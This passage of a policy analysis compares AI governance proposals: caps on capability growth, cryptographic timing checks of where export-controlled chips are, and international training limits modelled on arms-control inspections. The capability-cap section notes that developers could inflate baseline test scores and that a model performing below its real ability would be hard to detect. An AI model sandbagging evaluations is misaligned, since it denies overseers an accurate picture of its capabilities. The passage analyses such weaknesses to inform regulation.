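According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Under the bill, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or what goes into developing them. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs is easier to check, but better algorithms would weaken it, just as they would weaken a cap on compute permits. Ball's estimate implies that algorithmic efficiency grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer would have to halve its actual compute every year to keep its effective compute from more than doubling.

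A limit on capability growth avoids this difficulty, but it depends on tests and gives developers a reason to inflate their first score. If a company may double its score in a year, reporting 10 when the true score is 8 lets it reach 20 instead of 16. In 1990, utilities would have had the same incentive to overstate their past emissions if nobody had kept records of them. Evaluators inside the company might catch an inflated score, but would find it harder to tell whether a model was performing below its real ability.

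Supporters can point to the bill's own delay, since every other safeguard takes months or years to set up. A rule designed for this year's models may also work badly for the next generation. Slower growth would give regulators and researchers time to catch up. Opponents can answer that a limit on American companies alone would mainly help their foreign competitors, and that Congress would be giving a small agency one of the largest economic decisions in the country. The limit might also protect the leading company, since a company that starts behind cannot catch up if everyone must grow at the same rate.

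A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies would go beyond limiting capability growth and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI far more capable than any human. It would also create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### Checking where a chip is

US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but chips sold elsewhere can still end up there. According to Hashim and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress at hearings in December 2026 that he had not known the company's chips were being diverted to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed.

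A location check would replace such assurances with a measurement. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 4 milliseconds there and back must come from within 400 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore and someone has moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply but could not make the chip seem to be in Singapore, because no signal travels faster than light.

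The method has limits. A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from a computer near the server, and a chip that never goes online can't reply. The check also wouldn't flag chips that a Chinese company legally rents in Malaysia, because they would be where the seller said they were.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House version followed. The act would require location checks on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Nvidia has since developed optional software that lets customers track the location of their chips, in effect a partial pilot of such checks.

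Privacy is a smaller problem here than with road charges, because the check concerns equipment in data centres and reveals only a rough distance. But customers may not believe that the monitoring will stop there. Nvidia argues that compulsory back doors and remote off-switches would help hackers. Some evidence supports the objection about trade. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of one of its chips, citing American calls for tracking. If buyers elsewhere turned to Chinese chips for the same reason, the United States would lose sales and know less about where computing takes place.

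Location checks are still the most workable of these proposals because they enforce a rule that already exists and don't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is.

### Limits across borders

On the day Sanders presented his bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, had already published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the training limit.

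If algorithms improved at the same fourfold yearly rate, one chip could do the work of those 16 after two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

On-site inspection once seemed outlandish. In 1946 the United States proposed international inspection of atomic work, and the Soviet Union rejected it as interference and later as espionage. The two countries could not agree on how many inspections a year were needed to police a full ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and underground tests continued.

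The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection in the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked what left through the gates and could X-ray some containers, but did not enter the production lines. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty. The inspections stopped in 2001, and the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

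These cases suggest that rivals can accept inspectors, even after 41 years of refusing. They also show that treaties tend to cover what each side can verify. Large data centres use enough electricity to be hard to hide, and few companies make the chips inside them. But a data centre serving customers looks much like one training a banned model, which makes compliance harder to check than with missiles, which inspectors can count as they leave a plant. An inspector who examined the programs to tell the difference would see the developer's most valuable secrets.

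### Ratings on the seven factors

| Factor | Approval before release | Limits on capability growth | Chip location checks | International training limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of the existing method | Partly, tests before release missed earlier problems | No | Yes, chips reach China despite controls | No |
| Crisis | Partly, the incidents of 2026 | Partly, the same incidents | Partly, the Nvidia hearings | Partly, the incidents of 2026 |
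| Advocacy coalition | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Pilot | Partly, the administration's current practice | No | Partly, Nvidia's optional software | No |
| Academic framing | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Gains for established players or the treasury | Partly, a barrier to new rivals | Unclear, possibly for the leader | Partly, for American AI developers but not Nvidia | No |
| Measurability | Weak | Weak for abilities, better for compute | Yes, within a few hundred kilometres | Partly, large sites only |

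The entries for crisis are the most likely to change. The incidents of 2026 have led to bills and executive orders, but none has killed identifiable people, as happened in 1937.
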